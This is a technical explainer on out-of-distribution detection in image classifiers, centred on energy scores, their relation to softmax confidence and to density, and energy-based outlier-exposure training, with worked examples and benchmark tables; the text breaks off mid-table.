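# Energy Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Their Use in Generating Boundary-Case Training Data

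## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts inputs such as photographs or sentences into a fixed list of classes. An OOD detector computes a score for each input, and the system sets aside any input whose score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Researchers compute one such score, the energy score, from the classifier's raw outputs. They have also used it to steer image generators towards examples near the edge of the training data, and then trained classifiers on the resulting images.

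A camera on a bird feeder might use software that sorts each picture into one of twelve garden bird species. The software produces one output per species, then converts these into twelve probabilities that add up to one. If a squirrel climbs onto the feeder, the software still has to divide all the probability among the twelve birds, and it might report about an 80% chance of a blackbird. The manufacturer could add an "other" class, but that class would need its own training pictures, and nobody knows in advance what will turn up on the feeder.

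Mislabelling a squirrel does no harm, but the same error can be harmful elsewhere. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give examples: a diagnostic model that classifies an unknown disease as a known one, or a self-driving car that keeps driving through a scene unlike any in its training data when it should hand control to a human.

### Inside and outside

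In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same kind of data as the training set and have the same classes, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs about forty detectors through common tests, defines the terms by label alone. An input is ID if its true class is one of the classifier's classes, and OOD otherwise. By that definition the squirrel is OOD because squirrel is not one of those classes, however ordinary the photograph.

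Some out-of-distribution (OOD) images resemble the training pictures more than others do. A greenfinch, if it is not one of the twelve species, is near-OOD because its feathers, beak and pose resemble those in the training pictures. A garden chair is far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues sort their test sets into the two groups either by what the images show or by how difficult they have proved in practice, so the line between near and far is partly a convention.

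Researchers call the arrival of a new class a semantic shift. A covariate shift is a change of appearance within the same classes, such as a robin in a snowstorm or drawn in crayon. A domain shift is a change in the whole kind of data, for instance from photographs to sketches. Usage of the term "OOD" varies. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists all three shifts as sources of OOD inputs, whereas most benchmarks test only for new classes.

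Anomaly detection and open-set recognition have much the same aim as OOD detection. According to Lu and colleagues, anomaly detection usually starts from normal examples without class labels and looks for perceptual defects. Open-set recognition looks for new classes while classifying the known ones. Lu and colleagues distinguish it from OOD detection because its new classes come from the same domain as the known ones, but Zhang and colleagues regard the two as the same problem and say that separate benchmarks have kept researchers from comparing methods.

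### Softmax and the first baseline

The raw number that a classifier outputs for a class is a logit. To turn logits f₁, …, f_K for K classes into probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Suppose there are only three species, with logits 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Increasing the first logit from 4 to 6 raises its probability to 99.1%. The exponential grows so fast that modest differences between logits can produce probabilities close to 100%. Subtracting 3 from all three logits changes nothing, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level.

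The earliest common detector, introduced by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, uses the highest softmax probability as the score and rejects inputs for which it is low. The method needs no retraining and works with any softmax classifier. It looks unpromising at first because the probabilities, taken at face value, are badly inflated. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. In an example from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a classifier of animals and vehicles gave 0.99 to a photograph of a house number and 1.0 to a picture of the kind it was trained to classify.

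The baseline can still work because a detector only needs to rank inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that ID inputs tend to get higher top probabilities than OOD inputs, so a threshold can separate many OOD inputs from ID ones even when all the probabilities are high. Salehi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and call its baseline "nontrivial to surpass".

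### FPR95 and AUROC

Accuracy is a poor measure for a detector, because one that accepts every input is nearly always right when out-of-distribution inputs are rare. Researchers mostly report two other metrics. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines both with in-distribution (ID) as the positive class.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower values are better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random ID input scores as more ID-like than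 a random OOD input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

Here are twenty invented scores, with high meaning ID-like:

| Inputs | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|
| Ten ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 |
| Ten OOD | 0.96, 0.88, 0.79, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.51, 0.45, 0.38, 0.30 |

To accept at least 95% of the ten ID inputs, the detector must accept all ten, so the threshold is the lowest ID score, 0.62. Five of the ten OOD inputs score at least that high, so FPR95 is 50%. This result depends on a single low-scoring ID picture. If the detector had to accept only nine ID inputs, the threshold would rise to 0.74 and only three OOD inputs would pass. AUROC compares every ID score with every OOD score, which gives 100 pairs. Three ID inputs score higher than the OOD input at 0.96, six score higher than the one at 0.88, and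 so on. In total, the ID score is higher in 85 pairs, so AUROC is 85%.

Some papers, including *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), treat OOD rather than ID as the positive class. FPR95 is then the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the scores above, catching all ten OOD inputs means rejecting every input that scores 0.96 or lower, including seven of the ten ID inputs, so FPR95 is 70% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

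### The usual test sets

Nobody can sample from all the images outside a model's training distribution, so researchers train the model on one public dataset and use other datasets, with different classes, as the out-of-distribution examples.

The small-image benchmark uses CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. Both contain 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images each. The out-of-distribution images come from SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns), and three sets of scenes, Places365, LSUN and iSUN. Liang and colleagues made two small-format versions of LSUN, one by cutting out random patches and the other by shrinking whole pictures. The table gives the softmax baseline's FPR95 on CIFAR-10, measured by Liu and colleagues, and on CIFAR-100, measured by Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) in *Dream the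 Impossible*.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.49 | 87.35 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 79.35 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 81.65 |
| LSUN | 30.80 (patches), 52.15 (shrunk) | 76.40 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 76.00 |
| Average | 51.04 | 80.15 |

With a hundred classes, the baseline accepts four in five out-of-distribution inputs. The number of classes probably explains much of the gap between the two columns, but it may not explain all of it, because the columns come from different networks. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, varied only the number of classes, using larger photographs, and the baseline's FPR95 worsened from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

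The large-image arrangement uses ImageNet-100. According to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), it consists of 100 classes picked at random from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its outsiders are the four sets that Huang and Li assembled for ImageNet-1k itself:

- iNaturalist: 10,000 images from 110 classes of plants
- SUN: 10,000 images from 50 mostly natural scenes, such as forests and icebergs
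- Places: 10,000 images from 50 further scene categories
- Textures: the whole set of 5,640 images

Huang and Li selected the classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet-1k. On ImageNet-100, Du and colleagues report a baseline FPR95 of 31.80% for iNaturalist, 47.60% for SUN, 47.10% for Places and 65.80% for Textures. The baseline's average FPR95 is 48.08% and its average AUROC is 90.01%.

Zhang and colleagues class most of these older sets as far-OOD, and they leave out the resized LSUN images because of visible artefacts. Their tests cover both near-OOD and far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1k, the softmax baseline does better on far-OOD images, as expected, with an AUROC of 85.2% against 76.0% on near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-100 the order flips, with 77.8% for far and 80.3% for near, so similarity to the training data is not the only thing that makes an OOD image hard to detect. On near-OOD images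 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the baseline still beats every other method that leaves the trained classifier unchanged, except one that rescales the logits before the softmax.

Detectors still often mistake a known class in an unfamiliar style, such as a crayon drawing of a robin, for an OOD input. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of the known classes to the ID side of the ImageNet-1k test, the baseline's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most of the other detectors also lost more than ten points.

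### Outlier exposure

A detector that computes scores from an already trained classifier depends on what that classifier learned, so outlier exposure changes the training. Hendrycks and colleagues train the classifier on its usual labelled images together with auxiliary outliers, which are real images from another source, and add a second term to the loss, which training minimizes. The first term rewards predicting the correct class on ID images, and the second is smallest when the classifier assigns equal probability to every class on an outlier. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of images scraped from the web, after the researchers had removed the CIFAR images. Outlier exposure raised the softmax baseline's average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100.

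Training on a sample of outliers is meant to help the network detect outliers in general, and there is some evidence that it does. A classifier of house numbers, after exposure to photographs of natural scenes, became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs, which look nothing like those scenes. But a suitable sample can be hard to get. Liang and colleagues had already objected that OOD examples can be "infinitely many". Du and colleagues stress the labour of gathering the images and removing any that belong to ID classes, which would otherwise train the classifier to be less confident on ID images. Outliers are also harder to find when a classifier covers more classes, because fewer images fall outside them. Zhang and colleagues ran no outlier-exposure methods on ImageNet-1k, partly because they had difficulty finding training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers.

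Outliers can also be generated, but early attempts helped little. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise to training images, but the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. They also tested a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator trained in competition with a second network, using a published method for producing images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 this raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. Generators of this type could not reliably produce larger or more varied images, so the comparison reflects the limits of 2018 tools more than the value of generated outliers in general.

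### Diffusion models

The later image methods rely on diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise in the result. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image. That image is a weighted sum of a clean picture and noise, with known weights, so subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean picture. The sampler uses the estimate to compute a slightly less noisy image, and repeats until no noise remains. Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of captioned images from the web, steers this process with text by converting a written prompt into vectors and feeding them to the network at every step. To make the picture follow the prompt more closely,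 the sampler predicts the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference.

A prompt such as "a high-quality photo of a jellyfish" produces images of jellyfish, which are of little use as outliers if jellyfish are already among the known classes. The most useful outliers lie just beyond those classes, and Du and colleagues observe that these are hard to describe in words without knowing what they look like.

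## The energy score of an ordinary classifier

A classifier's logits give a numerical measure of how unfamiliar an image is, with no need to describe the image in words. The energy score E(x) combines all the logits for an input x into a single number:

E(x) = −log( exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)) )

Low energy suggests that an input is in-distribution (ID), and high energy suggests that it is out-of-distribution (OOD), so a detector accepts every input whose energy is below a threshold. The method needs one run of an existing classifier and no retraining. Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2020. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019), which they built on, had shown that the logits of any classifier also define an energy for each input.

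### From logits to energy

An energy-based model gives each possible configuration a number, its energy. The Gibbs distribution, a formula from statistical physics, converts energies into probabilities so that lower energy means higher probability. Liu and colleagues apply it to the possible labels of one fixed input. If the pairing of input x with label y has energy E(x, y), then

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−E(x, j)/T)

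The temperature T is a positive number, and the smaller it is, the more strongly the probabilities favour the label with the lowest energy. A softmax with the same temperature gives

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(f_j(x)/T)

The two formulas match if E(x, y) = −f_y(x), so a label with a high logit has low energy. The energy of the input as a whole comes from the denominator. Liu and colleagues use what physicists call the free energy, the value E(x) for which exp(−E(x)/T) equals that denominator. Taking logarithms gives

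E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(f_j(x)/T)

and setting T = 1 gives the score at the start of this section.

For the three bird species with logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00. They add up to 58.32, so E(x) is −4.07, close to −4, the negative of the largest logit. The sum of K exponentials is at least as large as the largest one and at most K times as large. At T = 1, E(x) therefore lies between −f_max(x) − log K and −f_max(x), where f_max(x) is the largest logit. That range is 2.3 wide for ten classes and 6.9 wide for a thousand, so the smaller logits can affect the energy more when there are many classes.

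As T approaches zero, E(x) approaches minus the largest logit. At very high T, it approaches minus the average logit, apart from a constant that is the same for every input. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that FPR95 rose with T, so they recommend T = 1, which leaves the score with no parameter to tune.

### What the top softmax probability leaves out

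The softmax baseline's score is the highest class probability, and its logarithm is

log max p(y | x) = f_max(x) + E(x)

Adding the same number to every logit raises f_max(x) and lowers E(x) by that number, so their sum does not change. For example, two inputs with logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) have the same differences between logits, so softmax gives both inputs probabilities of 99.95%, 0.03% and 0.01%. Their energies are about −10.0 and −5.0, so an energy threshold of −7 separates them, while no threshold on the top probability can.

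The CIFAR-10 image and the house number that Liu and colleagues compared had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, and energies of −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity above, their largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1. Liu and colleagues argue that ID inputs usually have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference that a detector could use.

### Results without retraining

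To compare the scores, Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a widely used convolutional image classifier, on each CIFAR dataset and tested it on six OOD sets. They computed both scores from the same trained network, so classification accuracy was the same. The table shows FPR95 in per cent.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
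| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 83.29 | 79.41 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 84.59 | 85.82 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 82.84 | 80.56 |
| LSUN (patches) | 30.80 | 8.26 | 66.54 | 35.32 |
| LSUN (shrunk) | 52.15 | 27.58 | 82.42 | 79.47 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 82.80 | 81.04 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 80.41 | 73.60 |

On CIFAR-10, energy does much better than softmax on every OOD set. On CIFAR-100, about three quarters of the average gain comes from the LSUN patches. Over the other five sets, energy lowers FPR95 by only about two points on average, and on SVHN it does slightly worse than softmax. With SVHN as the ID data and CIFAR-10 among the OOD sets, energy lowers the average FPR95 from 22.52% to 13.83%.

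AUROC improved less on CIFAR-10, from 90.90% to 91.88% on average. It fell from 88.50% to 85.22% on Textures and from 91.89% to 90.96% on SVHN, even though FPR95 improved on both. Energy must therefore do worse than softmax at some other thresholds, probably because some texture and house-number images have very low energies and would pass even a strict threshold.

Energy had mixed results against other scores for trained classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it reached 33.01%, slightly better than the 35.71% of the method of Liang and colleagues, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input. On CIFAR-100, a score based on the distance between an image's features and the class averages reached 54.04%, far better than energy's 73.60%. Liu and colleagues point out that such methods have settings to tune, sometimes with extra data.

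Energy's advantage over softmax disappears on ImageNet-100. For a ResNet-34, another convolutional network, Gao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 48.68% with energy and 48.08% with softmax, and average AUROCs of 89.46% and 90.01%. Energy is better on Textures by FPR95 (63.80% against 65.80%) but worse by AUROC (80.54% against 83.34%), as on CIFAR-10. On Places it is worse by both measures.

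### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues say the score works because energy follows the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common images like x are in the data. Later papers have repeated this claim. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), for example, calls energy "provably aligned with the density of inputs" and uses it as the main score for that reason.

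The mathematical part of the claim comes from Grathwohl and colleagues. They define a joint density over images and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x))/Z, and add it up over the labels:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the integral of the numerator over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the total probability equal one. Z is intractable for images, but it is the same for every input. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the negative log-density as −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z and drop log Z because it doesn't affect how a detector ranks inputs.

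Almost any function E that assigns a number to each image defines a density in this way, as long as Z is finite. Gao and colleagues therefore call the density "model-defined". Whether it resembles the distribution of the real images depends on training.

Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. At T = 1 it equals

−log p(y | x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

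A second network could have logits f_j(x) + c(x), where c(x) is any function of the input that is the same for every class. Both E(x, y) and E(x) fall by c(x), so the class probabilities and the loss are unchanged on every image, and the accuracy is the same. If c(x) = E(x), the new energy is zero everywhere and the detector can no longer rank inputs. If c(x) = 2E(x), the new energy is −E(x) and the ranking is reversed. Cross-entropy therefore does not determine E(x), and a low loss alone cannot prove that energy tracks density.

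Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves an ordinary classifier's class probabilities unchanged but alters log p(x). They trained their joint energy-based model (JEM) to use that freedom to represent the density of the images. The training objective is the sum of log p(y | x), which cross-entropy handles, and log p(x). To increase log p(x), each training step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. Generating each sample takes many small steps through the space of images, and training can become unstable.

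Liu and colleagues argue from the gradient of cross-entropy. A training step lowers the energy of the correct label and raises the energies of the other labels. E(x) smoothly approximates the correct label's energy when that label dominates, so they conclude that training lowers E(x) on ID data overall.

A small calculation shows when this argument holds. If a training step acts directly on the logits, it raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 minus that class's probability, and lowers each other logit in proportion to its own class's probability. Starting from logits 4, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, a step of size 1 gives about 4.06, 0.95 and −0.02, and E(x) falls from −4.07 to −4.12. If the third class is correct, the same step gives 3.06, 0.95 and 0.98, and E(x) rises to −3.28. For small steps, E(x) cannot rise while the correct class has at least half the probability.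 Most training images reach that probability, so the argument is plausible for training data.

OOD detection also requires energy to stay higher on other images, and cross-entropy contains no term for those. The classes share most of the network's weights, so a step that lowers the energy of a blackbird photograph may also lower that of a squirrel photograph. To match density, energies would also have to follow how common different ID images are. A kingfisher might be rare at the feeder but so distinctive that the classifier gives it a very high logit and therefore a low energy. Ordinary classifier training has no loss term that acts directly on the energies, though fine-tuning on outliers can add one.

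Even a model that learns a density may be a poor detector. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC against SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, was 5%, so when a CIFAR-10 image was paired with an SVHN image, Glow gave the SVHN image the higher density about 95% of the time. One explanation they discuss is that density is different from probability mass. In a bell-shaped distribution with thousands of dimensions, the centre has the highest density, but almost no samples fall near it because the region around it is so small. An unusual image could likewise have a high density and still be very unlikely as a sample.

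JEM's density detected out-of-distribution images better than Glow's but worse than JEM's own class probabilities. The table compares the AUROC of the density and the top softmax probability for JEM trained on CIFAR-10. The last column uses the energy of the ordinary classifier that Liu and colleagues tested. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| OOD test set | JEM, density | JEM, softmax | Ordinary classifier, energy |
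|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 67% | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| CelebA | 75% | 79% | 78% |

The networks and training methods differ, so small gaps mean little. But on SVHN and CIFAR-100, the energy of a classifier with no density training separates the sets much better than JEM's density does. This is hard to explain if the energy score works by estimating density. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, trained energy-based models as density estimators on images and tabular data. On most datasets, these models were no better at OOD detection than other density estimators.

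### Why the score can still work

A reversed energy ranking is possible in principle, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. In most classifiers the last layer computes each logit as f_j(x) = w_j · h(x) + b_j, where h(x) is the vector of features from the previous layer, w_j is a vector of weights for class j and b_j is a constant. For each training image, gradient descent changes the w_j by amounts that add up to zero across the classes, and does the same for the b_j, because the upward push on the correct class's logit equals the total downward push on the others.

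The average of the weight vectors therefore stays at its starting value, which is usually small. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks weights during training, moves it closer to zero. As a result, the average logit usually stays near zero for every input, and c(x) can vary only slightly. The balance is exact for plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, but not for optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step for each weight separately.

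If the average logit is near zero, low energy means that at least one logit is far above the average. Training produces this gap on ID images because the loss falls as the correct class's logit rises above the others. An unfamiliar image often has fewer of the features that raise any one logit, so its largest logit tends to be smaller. The loss doesn't guarantee this, and an image of a house number or texture can still strongly activate the features of a known class.

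The same calculation qualifies the idea that energy works because softmax discards the logits' overall level. Since log p(j | x) = f_j(x) + E(x) for every class j, averaging over the classes gives

average of log p(j | x) = average logit + E(x)

If the average logit is zero, E(x) equals the average log-probability over all classes. A pair of logit vectors such as (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4), with averages of 4.33 and −0.67, would then be unusual. The full set of softmax probabilities would already contain the information in E(x), much of it in the tiny probabilities of the unlikely classes. The baseline would miss that information because it uses only the largest probability.

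### Class offsets and newer scores

Some classes may get higher logits than others on ID data even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) try to remove these offsets by subtracting from each class's logit its average over at most 5,000 ID validation images. They then compute the energy from the adjusted logits.

Suppose the average logits of three classes are 3, 1 and 0. An image with logits (8, 1, 0) has an energy of −8.00, and one with logits (3, 6, 0) has an energy of −6.05. Subtracting the averages gives (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), which both have an energy of −5.01. These centred energies are equal because each image's top logit is 5 above the average for that class.

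Centring does not remove the problem with c(x), because the subtracted averages are the same for every image and cannot cancel a shift that varies between images. Used alone, centring slightly lowered the average AUROC on ordinary OOD images across the classifiers that Gursoy and Mansard tested, from 81.82% to 81.27%. They recommend the centred version only as one part of a combined score.

TriScore combines the energy score with two other measurements. One estimates how far an image's features would have to move to erase the top class's lead over the next four, and the other measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. TriScore puts all three on a common scale using ID images, then gives more weight to any that is unusually high for a given image. It needs three forward and three partial backward passes through the classifier, while the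 energy score alone needs one forward pass.

Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore mainly for adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. These are still ID if the definition is based on labels, since an altered photograph of a robin still shows a robin, but in this test the detector is supposed to reject them. On each of the four classifiers tested, TriScore had the best average AUROC over ten attacks, between 62% and 72%. The attacks targeted only the classifier, and Gursoy and Mansard say TriScore does not withstand an attacker who also targets the detector.

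The same study compares fifteen existing scores on ordinary OOD images, with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. The table gives AUROC in per cent for four of the scores, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD results. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Average |
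|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 80.63 | 87.13 | 79.78 | 81.53 | 82.27 |
| Largest logit | 83.02 | 91.86 | 75.92 | 80.23 | 82.76 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 92.09 | 70.70 | 77.27 | 80.69 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 92.83 | 83.82 | 84.97 | 86.23 |

Energy outperforms the softmax baseline on both convolutional networks but does worse than it on both transformers, by nine points on ViT-B/16. On average it ranks tenth of the fifteen. The networks differ in training as well as design, so the table is not enough to tell which causes the drop. Some dependence on the network is expected, however, because the training loss does not determine the energy.

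GEN does better than energy on all four networks. It is a generalised form of entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. GEN uses only the softmax probabilities, so its advantage cannot come from the overall level of the logits. CADRef has the highest average, 87.12%. It compares an image's features with those of the training images, so it needs the training data during set-up. TriScore averages 82.67% on these ordinary images, behind seven of the fifteen methods.

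In the ResNet-50 results, energy does better than softmax on far-OOD images, with an AUROC of 89.46% compared with 85.23%. On near-OOD images, which include more of the difficult boundary cases, the two are almost equal, at 75.89% for energy and 76.02% for softmax.

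## Training on real outliers and choosing the hard ones

Cross-entropy does not fix a classifier's energies, so Liu and colleagues adjust them to widen the energy gap between ID and OOD images. They fine-tune a trained classifier with an extra loss term that lowers the energy of ID images and raises the energy of auxiliary outliers.

### A loss with two energy margins

The loss adds two energy penalties to the usual cross-entropy L_CE:

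L = L_CE + λ (L_in + L_out)

L_in = average over ID images of max(0, E(x) − m_in)²

L_out = average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The constants m_in and m_out are called margins, and m_in is the lower of the two. An ID image adds to the loss only if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier only if its energy is below m_out. Each penalty grows with the square of the distance to the margin. Liu and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.1.

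For CIFAR-10, the best margins were −23 for ID images and −5 for outliers. Suppose the classifier initially assigns an energy of −11 to an ID image and −7 to an outlier. The ID image is 12 above its margin, so its penalty is 12² = 144, while the outlier is 2 below its margin, so its penalty is 2² = 4. Fine-tuning will therefore mostly lower the energies of ID images at first.

The main text of the paper swaps the candidate margins, giving −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. If m_in were −5 and m_out −23, the loss would penalize neither image in the example, so it would do nothing to separate them. Appendix B gives the margins in the order the loss requires, with best values of −23 (CIFAR-10) and −27 (CIFAR-100) for m_in, and −5 for m_out on both.

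Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin, which only required outlier energies to exceed ID energies by a fixed amount. The difference settled during training but the energies kept drifting, so the researchers preferred two margins. Performance depended little on m_out within the range they tested, but setting m_in too low made training difficult and worsened detection.

### Results against softmax-based outlier exposure

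Liu and colleagues compared this loss with the original outlier exposure, which evens out the softmax probabilities on outliers. They fine-tuned the same network with each loss, using the same outliers, for ten passes through the ID training data. The table shows FPR95 in per cent.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
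| Textures | 12.94 | 5.34 | 61.11 | 57.01 |
| SVHN | 4.36 | 1.04 | 65.91 | 28.97 |
| Places365 | 19.07 | 9.00 | 57.92 | 51.23 |
| LSUN (patches) | 2.89 | 1.67 | 21.92 | 16.04 |
| LSUN (shrunk) | 5.59 | 1.25 | 69.36 | 64.83 |
| iSUN | 6.32 | 1.60 | 72.39 | 67.23 |
| Average | 8.53 | 3.32 | 58.10 | 47.55 |

Energy fine-tuning has the lower FPR95 on every set. On CIFAR-100, more than half of the average gain comes from SVHN, and the gain on the other five sets averages about five points. The fine-tuned network also still has a much higher FPR95 on three sets than the older score based on distances to class averages in feature space, which reached 39.39% on Textures, 21.23% on the shrunken LSUN scenes and 26.10% on iSUN. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

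Classification hardly suffered. The error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.16% to 4.87%, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 24.04% to 24.58%.

As in the original outlier exposure, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, minus the CIFAR images. The dataset's creators have since withdrawn it because other researchers showed that it contained offensive and prejudicial pictures. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) replaced it with OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, which they shrank to CIFAR size, but it worked less well. They point out that CIFAR's creators picked its images from Tiny Images, so the rest of Tiny Images closely resembles the ID data in everything but its classes.

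### The ideal solution is a binary classifier

Bitterwolf and colleagues also worked out which energies would minimise this loss if the network could represent any function and had unlimited data. Take one image x, and let p be the probability that it came from the ID data and not from the training outliers, with both sources equally likely beforehand. For an energy between the two margins, the expected penalty is

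p (E − m_in)² + (1 − p) (m_out − E)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

E = p · m_in + (1 − p) · m_out

The ideal energy is a weighted average of the two margins, where the ID margin has weight p, the probability that the image is ID, and the OOD margin has weight 1 − p. With an ID margin of −23 and an OOD margin of −5, the ideal energy is −5 − 18p. This is −21.2 when p is 0.9, −14 when p is 0.5, and −6.8 when p is 0.1.

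The network can reach the required energy by adding the same amount to every logit, which leaves the class probabilities, and therefore the cross-entropy, unchanged. Both parts of the loss can therefore be at their minimum on the same image.

A binary classifier trained to separate ID images from the training outliers would ideally output p. Since E falls steadily as p rises, the two methods rank all images in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR95. After this kind of training, an image's energy therefore depends on how common the image is in the ID data compared with the outliers, rather than on the ID data alone.

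The choice of training outliers can change the energy a detector learns to give the same picture. For the bird-feeder classifier, suppose a photograph of a greenfinch, which is not one of the twelve species, looks quite similar to the ID pictures. If the training outliers are indoor scenes, such a picture might be a hundred times rarer among them than among the ID pictures. Its p is then 0.99 and its ideal energy is −22.8, so the detector accepts it. If the outliers include many other birds, the same picture might be nine times more common among them than among the ID pictures, which makes its p 0.1 and its ideal energy −6.8.

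Uniform random noise is an extreme choice of training outliers because every possible image is equally likely in it. The ideal energy then ranks images by their density in the ID data, as expected under the density interpretation of energy. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from noise, it detected noise perfectly and averaged an AUROC of only 45.90% on the seven other test sets, which is worse than guessing. Telling photographs from noise is so easy that the network learns almost nothing about other photographs.

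The softmax version of outlier exposure has a different ideal solution. If q is the highest class probability that a perfect classifier would give an ID image, the ideal top probability after training is

p · q + (1 − p) / K

where K is the number of classes. This score mixes the odds of being ID with the classifier's certainty about the class, and the mixture can fail. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a perfect classifier gives all countries equal probability when it sees that side. Outlier exposure teaches it to do the same for poker chips, and the softmax score cannot tell the two apart. A binary classifier can, and so can the energy loss.

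### The choice of outliers in practice

Real networks are trained on limited data and may stay far from the ideal solution, so Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods experimentally. Their binary classifier shared all layers except the last with the ordinary classifier. For Tiny Images, they used the networks published by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. For OpenImages, they trained their own. The table gives the average FPR95, in per cent, over six or seven test sets, which include the other CIFAR dataset and two kinds of noise and differ slightly between the two outlier collections.

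| ID data | Training outliers | Softmax outlier exposure | Energy margins | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 8.27 | 9.01 | 7.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 15.20 | 18.59 | 19.56 |
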